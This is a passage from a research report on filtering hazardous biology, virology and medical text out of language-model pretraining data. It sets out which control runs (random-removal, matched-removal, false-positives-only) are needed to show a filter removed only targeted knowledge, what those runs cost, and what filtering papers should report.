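The nested filters provide less evidence about topic-wide loss. The virus families that stayed in the database serve as a test of adjacent knowledge, and the two narrowest filters did well on it. The main exceptions were families with few test sequences, whose averages are unreliable.

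Widening the filter did affect the target, though. The narrowest and widest filters both removed every protein from viruses that infect humans. On a large group of those proteins that excludes viruses on biosecurity control lists, the widest filter raised the loss by 0.098 nats more than the narrowest. The filter that removed all viruses raised the loss on this group by 0.361 nats. Perhaps a quarter of the widest filter's effect on the target therefore came from removing proteins outside the target.

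Some of that extra effect came from the non-viral lookalikes. Adding them to the filter raised the average viral loss by another 0.036 nats at 650 million parameters and 0.086 nats at 3 billion, but made almost no difference in the two smallest models. Larger models apparently learn about viruses from similar proteins in other organisms, just as a language model may learn about a pathogen from ordinary biology.

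Nested filters can't fully replace a matched-removal run because each wider filter also removes the target. No model in the series keeps the target and loses only its surroundings. The comparison shows how much the surroundings matter once the target is gone, but they might matter more or less while it is still there.

An average over the whole target can also hide an uneven result. In the 650-million-parameter model without viruses, the large group of human-infecting viruses accounts for 82% of the harm. In the 3-billion-parameter model, about 78% of the harm falls on a single family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. The same filter raised the loss on influenza A proteins by only 0.008 nats at 650 million parameters. A developer worried about influenza would learn very little from the overall figure of 0.125 nats for all viral proteins.

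In one of the study's experiments, the researchers took the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the widest filter and fine-tuned it to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two models shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth, when both were fine-tuned. Without this control, the 63% figure might suggest that the filter had removed little that was specific to viruses.

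With only one training run per model, a single comparison could be partly luck. The effect on viral proteins grew at each of the five sizes, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck.

### Comparing slowdowns with the cost of lost volume

Converting a filtered model's loss into training computation lets us compare the filter's effect directly with the amount of data removed. Rathi and Radford trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical text. Among the largest models, those trained with document filtering needed about 30 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to do equally well on medical text, and those trained with token removal needed more than 7,000 times as much.

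If filtering affected a model only by reducing the amount of training data, removing 8% of the data would cause a slowdown of 1/0.92, or about 1.09 times. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, which by the same calculation gives about 1.2 times. Removing half of the corpus at random would give only 2 times.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. When developers give each parameter the same number of training tokens, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 1.8-billion-parameter model with a 30-fold slowdown in medicine therefore performs on medicine like a model with about 330 million parameters. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it performs like one with about 22 million.

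The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less certain than the first because it falls outside the measured range. The largest model in the series used only about 890 times as much computation as the smallest, so the figure probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered curve to models smaller than any the researchers trained. "More than 900 times" would be a safer reading, and it would still rule out the amount of data removed as the explanation.

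A slowdown measured only on the target can't show whether the filter removed only the knowledge it targets, because removing every biomedical document would also produce a huge slowdown on medical text. Multiple-choice questions in other subjects help here. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Comparing document filtering with token filtering also gives some evidence that the loss was targeted. Only about half of the tokens in the documents removed by document filtering were medical, according to the researchers' token labels. Token filtering kept the other half and still reduced medical ability more, so keeping the non-medical text didn't preserve medical knowledge.

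However, the comparison changes two things at once. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so the document filter also left many medical passages in the text it kept. Token filtering caught those passages, which may explain most of its advantage.

### Varying the threshold, the classifier and the labels

In a threshold sweep, researchers train several models with stricter and looser versions of the same filter. Rathi and Radford did this by removing between 3% and 50% of tokens, using 521-million-parameter models that each trained on about 10 billion tokens. The corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that training on less text would raise the loss by about 0.005 nats when 3% of tokens are removed and 0.13 nats when 50% are, if the removed text isn't replaced.

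With the loosest filters in the sweep, any sizeable rise in medical loss is therefore topic-wide or targeted. With the strictest, some of the damage to every subject must come from the volume of data removed. Consistent with this, stricter filters gave larger models a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but also lowered performance in every subject.

The sweep can also show whether filtering made the models weaker in general. Smaller unfiltered models do worse on both medicine and biology, so plotting their medical loss against their biology loss gives a line. A filter that only reduced the amount of training data would move a model along that line. The filtered models in this study are well off the line, with much higher medical loss than an unfiltered model with the same loss on other text.

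Rathi and Radford also compared six classifiers, each with its threshold set to remove exactly 20% of tokens. Their F1 scores on one set of labels ranged from 0.79 to 0.86, and the more accurate classifiers generally made more effective filters. Since all six removed the same amount, the differences in effectiveness must come from which tokens each classifier chose. This is close to the logic of a random-removal run, although even the worst classifier was far better than chance.

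Their label-noise experiment comes closer to random removal. The researchers randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels, so the filter kept some medical tokens and removed some ordinary ones. If they flip half of the labels, the labels carry no information and the filter removes a random half of the corpus.

Adding a little noise to a filter's labels makes it remove more text overall but less of its target. Suppose a filter flags 20 of every 100 tokens, and the researchers flip 10% of the labels. The filter now removes 18 of the originally flagged tokens and 8 of the others, 26 in total. If the volume of text removed caused the loss of medical ability, that ability should fall further. Instead, the slowdown on medical text shrank quickly with the first errors, then levelled off when the labels were already poor.

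This is probably the closest thing to a random-removal control in any published hazard-filter experiment, but it is imperfect. Random flips scatter the missing tokens across every document, while a real filter removes them in passages, and the share removed changes with the amount of noise. The experiment also can't separate harmless medical text from the rest, because the researchers counted all medical text as the target.

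Two other results suggest that random removal would barely reduce the targeted knowledge. When Rathi and Radford delayed filtering until 40% of the way through training, it became about ten times less effective, so a model evidently learns a lot from two-fifths of the target text. In a test of imperfect labels, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, which left half of the specialist text in the filtered corpus. The filtered models still reached the loss that an unfiltered model reaches after 85% of its training, so removing a random half of the target text was equivalent to losing about 15% of the training computation. Randomly removing 8% of the target text should have a much smaller effect.

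### Removing a subject, or the subject and its neighbours

Shilov and colleagues compared a weak and a strict filter for removing biology from English Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of tokens. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All models had 254 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers averaged the losses over three runs.

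The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model. A negative figure means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Filter | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The smaller volume of data can't explain the loss on biology, since both filtered models improved on general knowledge. By the calculation above, removing 3.7% of the tokens would be equivalent to losing about 4% of the computation, while the weak filter's effect on biology was equivalent to losing 95%.

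Widening the filter made the model much worse at the neighbouring subjects but only slightly worse at biology. In this experiment, text on medicine and chemistry therefore contributed little to the biology score once the biology articles were gone. A developer would have good reason to prefer the weak filter unless the remaining biology knowledge was dangerous.

A 95% penalty means a 20-fold slowdown, while a 96% penalty means a 25-fold slowdown. Because the penalties are rounded, the two slowdowns could be almost equal or could differ by more than half. When a penalty is close to 100%, the developer should also report the slowdown or the raw losses.

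Comparing a narrow filter with a broad one shows how far the damage spreads beyond a subject, but not what happens within it. Shilov and colleagues counted all of biology as the target, so their weak filter corresponds to removing the whole subject in a weapons experiment. To test whether a hazard filter is more precise than that, a developer would need to remove only the harmless biology articles in one run and only the hazardous ones in another.

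The same study includes a check on general weakness that takes little compute. The researchers worried that their alternative to filtering resisted fine-tuning only because it had produced a weaker model. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints (saved copies) of the filtered models, taken after 8,000 and 8,500 of the 9,689 steps, when the general loss was close to that of the weaker model. The weaker model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model did from its earlier checkpoint, so general weakness couldn't be the whole explanation.

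An earlier checkpoint of the unfiltered model can stand in for a missing random-removal run. If the filtered model is slightly worse than the unfiltered one on general text, the developer finds the unfiltered checkpoint with the same general loss and compares it with the filtered model on the target test. Any remaining difference can't come from general weakness. The match is rough, because an early checkpoint has trained with a higher learning rate than a finished model.

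Shilov and colleagues also repeated the whole experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the target, and found much the same trends. If they had tested every model on both subjects, each filter could also have served as the unrelated-subject control for the other.

### Gaps that grow with model size

The performance lost by training on less data shrinks as the corpus grows, as the scaling-law estimates showed. If a filter's effect grows instead, the reduced volume of data is not the cause.

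Roland and colleagues repeated their specialist-subject experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. At each size, they compared a model trained on everything with one trained on data that kept virology but excluded the other three subjects. The filtered models stayed close to the unfiltered ones on general text and virology at every size, but fell further behind on the three excluded subjects as the models grew.

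They also fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each lost subject to test how easily it could relearn the knowledge. Small filtered models recovered a lot, while larger ones recovered less, partly because half a million tokens is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training.

Rathi and Radford found the same trend for medicine. In the protein study, the effect of removing all viruses grew from 0.006 nats at 8 million parameters to 0.173 at 3 billion. The scale trend is weaker evidence there because every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens. Any harm from the smaller dataset had no reason to shrink as models grew, and repeated data may harm larger models more. The flat loss on non-viral proteins rules out data volume as the cause in that study.

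Part of the growth may come from the unit of measurement. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the same loss gap of 0.1 nats is equivalent to a 48% cut in training computation when the unfiltered loss is 3.0 and a 54% cut when it is 2.5. This effect is too small to explain a 30-fold slowdown, but it could exaggerate a modest trend.

A gap that grows with model size doesn't show that the loss is targeted. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on a specialist subject mainly by learning general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more from the specialist text itself, so they lose more when it is missing. This would be true of ordinary virology as well as weapons-related virology. To test whether the loss is targeted, a developer could train the matched-removal and filtered runs at two sizes and see whether M − F grows along with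 U − F.

It is also unclear how far the trend continues. Rathi and Radford suggest that the gap could close again in models large enough to learn from the few examples that a filter misses. Even *Deep Ignorance* studied models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the published results don't show whether this happens in much larger models.

### A filter that removes a fifth of the corpus

*DETER* is mainly about a way to make filtered models harder to fine-tune, but its baselines include an ordinary document filter, a token filter and an unlearning method. None of them is a random-removal or matched-removal run.

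The table shows how the document filter changed the loss relative to the unfiltered model. For the three question sets, a higher loss means the model assigns a lower probability to the text of the correct answer.

| Parameters | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
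| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |

The values in the general columns hardly change, probably because fresh web text replaced the 20% of tokens that the filter removed. The loss on medical questions rose by about the same amount at every size, whereas in the other studies the gap grew with size. That may be because the sizes here cover a narrower range, or because this study measures raw loss rather than computation.

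The biology results are more worrying, because the loss on biology questions rose a quarter to a third as much as the loss on medical questions. The filter evidently did some damage to the model's knowledge of this neighbouring subject, and the researchers trained no model that could show whether a cruder filter would have done more damage.

The classifier's accuracy suggests that much of the removed text was not medical. When the researchers tested a stricter threshold that selects only the top 5% of tokens, 94% of the selected documents were medical, and these made up 51% of all medical documents. If medical documents are about as long as others, medicine makes up roughly 9% of the corpus. A filter that removes 20% of the corpus must then remove at least as much non-medical text as medical text. Most of that non-medical text is probably on related subjects, since the classifier ranks documents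 by how medical they look.

On running text, the filter looks even less selective. In the smallest model, loss on biology paper abstracts rose 1.29 times as much as loss on medical articles. With a different training algorithm, the ratio was 1.41. The filter therefore seems to harm medicine about three times as much as biology on exam questions, but to harm biology more on text. Loss gaps on different kinds of text aren't strictly comparable, and biology abstracts may be harder to predict in general. Even so, two developers who each used only one of these tests could have reached opposite conclusions about the filter.

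The fine-tuning results suggest why the text test behaves this way. Fine-tuning on only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of one novel, brought the document-filtered models back to the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. That is too little text to teach much medicine. The models were probably relearning how medical papers are written, which would mean that part of the original gap in loss came from unfamiliarity with that style. A matched-removal run, with papers on other subjects removed instead, would have measured this directly.

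The researchers trained one model for each setting and fine-tuned each model three times. The changes on general questions, which range from −0.10 to +0.03, give a rough idea of the noise, and the changes on biology questions are well above it.

### Controls in the published studies

The last column of the table below lists the controls that would have added most to each study. For Chen and colleagues, it leaves out the random-removal run because they refilled the dataset after filtering. "Repeats" means separate pretraining runs with the same settings.

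| Study | Runs compared | How the runs match on tokens | Share removed | Adjacent test | Repeats | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Unfiltered, blocklist alone, blocklist with classifier | Same total, with some text repeated | 8.42% of main-stage documents for the strong filter | School and college biology questions | One | Random-removal and matched-removal |
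| Chen and colleagues | Unfiltered, filtered at several thresholds | Same number of examples, refilled from a larger pool | Not reported | Chemistry and biology questions | Not reported | Matched-removal |
| Rathi and Radford | Unfiltered, document filter, two token filters, noisy labels | Token filters process the same total but learn from fewer tokens | 3% to 50% of tokens in the sweep | Biology articles and questions | Single seed where reported | Random-removal (noisy labels come close) and matched-removal |
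| Shilov and colleagues | Unfiltered, biology removed, biology and neighbours removed | Same number of steps | 3.7% of tokens for the weak filter | Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment | Three | Random-removal and matched-removal |
| Roland and colleagues | Unfiltered, filtered with one specialist subject kept | One pass through the corpus | About 0.7% of tokens | None close to the removed subjects | Three below 2 billion parameters, one from there up | Matched-removal |
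| Maiwald and colleagues | Unfiltered, four nested filters | Same number of steps | 0.11% to 4.8% of entries | Virus families that the narrower filters kept | One | Matched-removal |
| *DETER* | Unfiltered, document filter, token filter | Same number of steps | 20% of tokens for the document filter | Biology questions and abstracts | One | Random-removal and matched-removal |

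## Choosing controls on a limited compute budget and reporting them

A control run takes as much compute to train as the filtered model it checks, which is probably the main reason most published studies leave controls out. A developer who has compute for only one more run should usually choose the matched-removal run, but the best choice depends on how much text the filter removes, how broad the subject is and what the developer wants to claim.

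### What two more runs cost

O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. They trained four models through the main stage, one unfiltered and three with filters of different strengths, and branched these into eight versions for the much shorter final stage. The contract comes to $119,000 for each of the four models. At that rate, adding a random-removal run and a matched-removal run would have raised the total by half, to $714,000.

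That is probably a high estimate, because the contract also covered the extra final-stage versions. One complete run took about 15,632 GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same type of chip, one run costs about $62,500 and two cost about $125,000.

Building the two-stage filter and running it over the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training one model, so each control would have taken about 120 times as much as the filter it tested.

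Developers can fit six runs into a compute budget for four by making each run smaller. Computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so cutting both by 18% reduces it by about a third. Here that would mean 5.6 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion, and 450 billion tokens instead of 550 billion. The unfiltered model would know slightly less about the target, which leaves the filter less to remove, but the two extra controls are worth that loss. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar trade when they trained their models only until the models scored 50% on the hazard test and used the remaining computation for filtering experiments.

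### Which control to train first

M − F already accounts for the loss of data volume, so a developer can measure the targeted loss without a random-removal run. That run mainly separates how much of the remaining drop comes from training on less data overall and how much comes from having less data on the subject.

The share of the corpus that the filter removes limits the volume loss, and the share of the subject's text that it removes limits the topic-wide loss. A filter that removes 0.1% of a corpus might still remove half of its text about one family of viruses. The larger the share of the subject's text that the filter removes, the more the developer needs a matched-removal run, although a narrow subject may not have enough harmless text to build one.

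The claim matters as much as the shares:

| Claim | What to train first |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the hazardous knowledge | No control. The unfiltered and filtered runs are enough, and fine-tuning attacks are a better use of the money. |
| The filter removed only the knowledge it targets | Matched-removal run |
| A more accurate classifier would spare more harmless knowledge | False-positives-only run |
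| The filter did no general harm | Repeats of the unfiltered and filtered runs, so that an equivalence test can rule out a drop that matters |

### Three filters of different sizes

For a filter that removes 0.1% of a 550-billion-token run, the corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that having less data raises the loss by about 0.00004 nats, which no experiment could detect. The developer can therefore skip the random-removal run and train a matched-removal run. The narrowest filter in the protein study is similarly small, yet it removed 13% of the viral proteins. With the hourly price and chip efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, and six operations per parameter per token, a 650-million-parameter protein model costs about $4,000 to train, so one matched-removal run at that size would have added little to the study's budget. Training the unfiltered, matched-removal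 and filtered models five times each would have cost about $60,000.

The strong keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed 8.42% of documents and left few close matches in the corpus, so a false-positives-only run would be easier to build than a matched-removal run. The developer would remove only the flagged documents that the classifier scored below 0.5, about 7.5% of all documents, and keep those it considered most likely to be hazardous. If this model's hazard score fell almost as far as the filtered model's, the filter would have worked mainly by reducing the overall amount of biology and medicine text. The next run should be a random-removal run, which could help explain the filtered model's small drop on MMLU.

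**A 20% filter.** The document filter in *DETER* targeted all of medicine, so there was no harmless medical text to use for a matched control. The best control would remove only the non-medical text that the filter caught by mistake, to show how much of the damage to the model's biology knowledge came from those mistakes. A random-removal run would only measure noise, because fresh text replaced what the filter removed. A developer who trained on less text would need that run to interpret any change in general ability. On the same cost assumptions as the protein example, the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, would cost around $400 to train. Four arms with five repeats each would cost less than $10,000, so cost is a poor reason to leave out controls at this scale.

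### Training the controls at small scale

A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the training tokens takes 1% of the computation of a full-size run. Twenty such models, enough for four arms with five repeats, would cost a fifth as much as one full-size run, or about $24,000 at the contract price above. The developer could then train only the unfiltered and filtered models at full size.

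*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested how well small models predict which training data is better for larger ones. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of pretraining data, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Comparing two versions with 150-million-parameter models correctly identified about 80% of the time which was better at 1 billion parameters, against 50% for guessing. Extrapolating from several sizes with a scaling law did no better. On some tests, the small models were better predictors when scored by the probability they gave the correct answer instead of by accuracy.

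The 80% figure is probably optimistic for control runs, because some of the 25 versions came from entirely different sources, while the arms of a filtering experiment share most of their text. A ranking also shows only which arm is better, but the developer needs the size of the gap to calculate each loss.

A filter's effect can also look smaller in small models, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models tends to widen with size. So if a small matched-removal run scores the same as the small filtered run, that is weak evidence that the filter causes no targeted loss at full size. If the small models show a clear targeted loss, the full-size models probably have one too.

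### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Several arms can share the early part of training. If the developer trains one model for 60% of the run, saves a checkpoint and continues from it four times, removing different text each time, the four arms take the compute of 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.2 full runs instead of four.

In October 2025, Nadkarni and colleagues published a general recipe for retraining from checkpoints on altered data. It requires the model's saved checkpoints, the internal state of the training algorithm at each one, and the training text in its original order. They used the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, because these materials are public. The recipe has three stages:

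1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at a particular checkpoint, such as facts that it has just learned.
2. Search the text between that checkpoint and the previous one for documents that may have caused the behaviour.
3. Change or replace those documents, retrain from the earlier checkpoint on the altered text, and compare the result with the original model.

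Over 96% of the replacement documents had exactly as many tokens as the originals, which kept the rest of the text in place.

The researchers tried the recipe on simple facts, gender bias and exam questions. For gender bias, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The retrained models showed less bias when working out which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to. For facts and exam questions, they removed relevant documents in some runs, and in others they moved relevant documents from a later stretch of training to an earlier one. Moving documents earlier raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on science questions it hadn't yet learned from 11.9% to 59.4%.

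Removing relevant documents usually lowered accuracy but did not always prevent learning. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned some of the knowledge from earlier text, learned it from relevant documents that the searches missed, or combined information from several documents.

In a filtering experiment that branches from an unfiltered checkpoint, all the arms would already have learned from the hazardous text in the shared part of training, so the filter would appear to do less than it really does. A late branch can show that the removed text mattered, but not how much of the targeted knowledge a model would have if it had never been trained on any of that text.

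Repeating runs also uses up some of the compute saved. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they retrained on identical text from the same checkpoint, which they attribute to splitting the work across GPUs. They ran each condition three to five times.

It would be better to keep all the text being tested out of the shared part of training. The developer trains one model on a corpus without the hazardous text or its harmless matches, then continues training it in three separate branches. One branch gets both kinds of text, another only the hazardous text, and the last only the harmless matches. These stand in for the unfiltered, matched-removal and filtered runs, respectively. The developer adds general text to the shorter branches to make all three the same length.

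Roland and colleagues provide some support for this design. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, then continued training separate copies on general text mixed with one specialist subject each. The copies had almost the same abilities as models trained from scratch on filtered data, and took a fifth of the computation. The specialist text was only 1% of the general text, and the researchers warn that the two methods may give different results when the share is larger. A model may also learn virology differently when all the virology text comes at the end of training instead of throughout.

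### Applying controls only to the final stage

Many developers end pretraining with a short stage of higher-quality text. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, a control that changes only this stage would cost about an eleventh as much as a full run, or about $5,700 at $4 per GPU-hour. They released the four checkpoints from the end of the main stage, so outsiders could run this control. The strongly filtered checkpoint would be the best starting point, because that model was trained on little of the hazardous text.

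This design tests the filter on only a small, unusual part of the corpus. Academic papers made up almost a quarter of the tokens in that final stage, so a filter aimed at biology probably removes more useful science there than from web pages. The results may not apply to the main stage.

Text from the end of training may also have an unusually large effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether adding synthetic text to pretraining could make models better aligned. Before further training, adding the text only near the end had a larger effect than spreading it throughout. After further training the pattern was less clear, with misalignment of 15.2% when the text came at the end and 13.2% when it came throughout. These results concern behavior, and knowledge may not follow the same pattern.

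### Sharing one random-removal run

A developer testing several filters on the same corpus can compare them all with one random-removal run if the filters remove similar shares of the corpus. By the corrected scaling law, removing 6% of 550 billion tokens raises the loss by about 0.002 nats and removing 10% raises it by about 0.004, a difference too small to matter. With 10 billion tokens, the increases are 0.010 and 0.018, so the developer should train random-removal runs at the smallest and largest shares and estimate the loss increases for shares in between.

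The shared run can't match each filter's pattern of document lengths and sources, and its errors shift every comparison in the same direction. If its model scores a point too low by chance, the estimated volume loss will be a point too high for every filter. Part of the compute saved by sharing should therefore go towards a second run with a new random draw.

### What a filtering paper should state

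Readers can judge a filter only if the paper reports what each run lost and how much the scores vary. Maiwald and colleagues give a good example of reporting two items on this checklist, the margin and the number of repeats.

| Item | What the paper should state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed share | Tokens removed, as a share of the corpus and of the subject, for each training stage | 2.5 billion tokens: 0.5% of the corpus and 10% of the biology text |
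| Refill method | Whether training was shorter, repeated text or used new text, and where any new text came from | Repeated 2.5 billion of the remaining tokens |
| Matching | The features used to match documents, and the balance on each one | Length, source, quality and reading level, with differences of 0.13 standard deviations or less; similarity to hazardous text still differed by 1.10 |
| Arms | Every model trained, including any left out of the main results, and the reason for omitting a control | Unfiltered, random-removal, matched-removal and filtered; no false-positives-only run, for lack of reliable labels |
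| Repeats | The number of runs per arm, what varied between them, and the spread of the differences | Five sets of four models with different starting parameters; standard deviation of 1.8 points |
| Margins | The largest drop that would not matter on each test of harmless ability, and when the developer chose it | 1.5 points on the general test, chosen before training |
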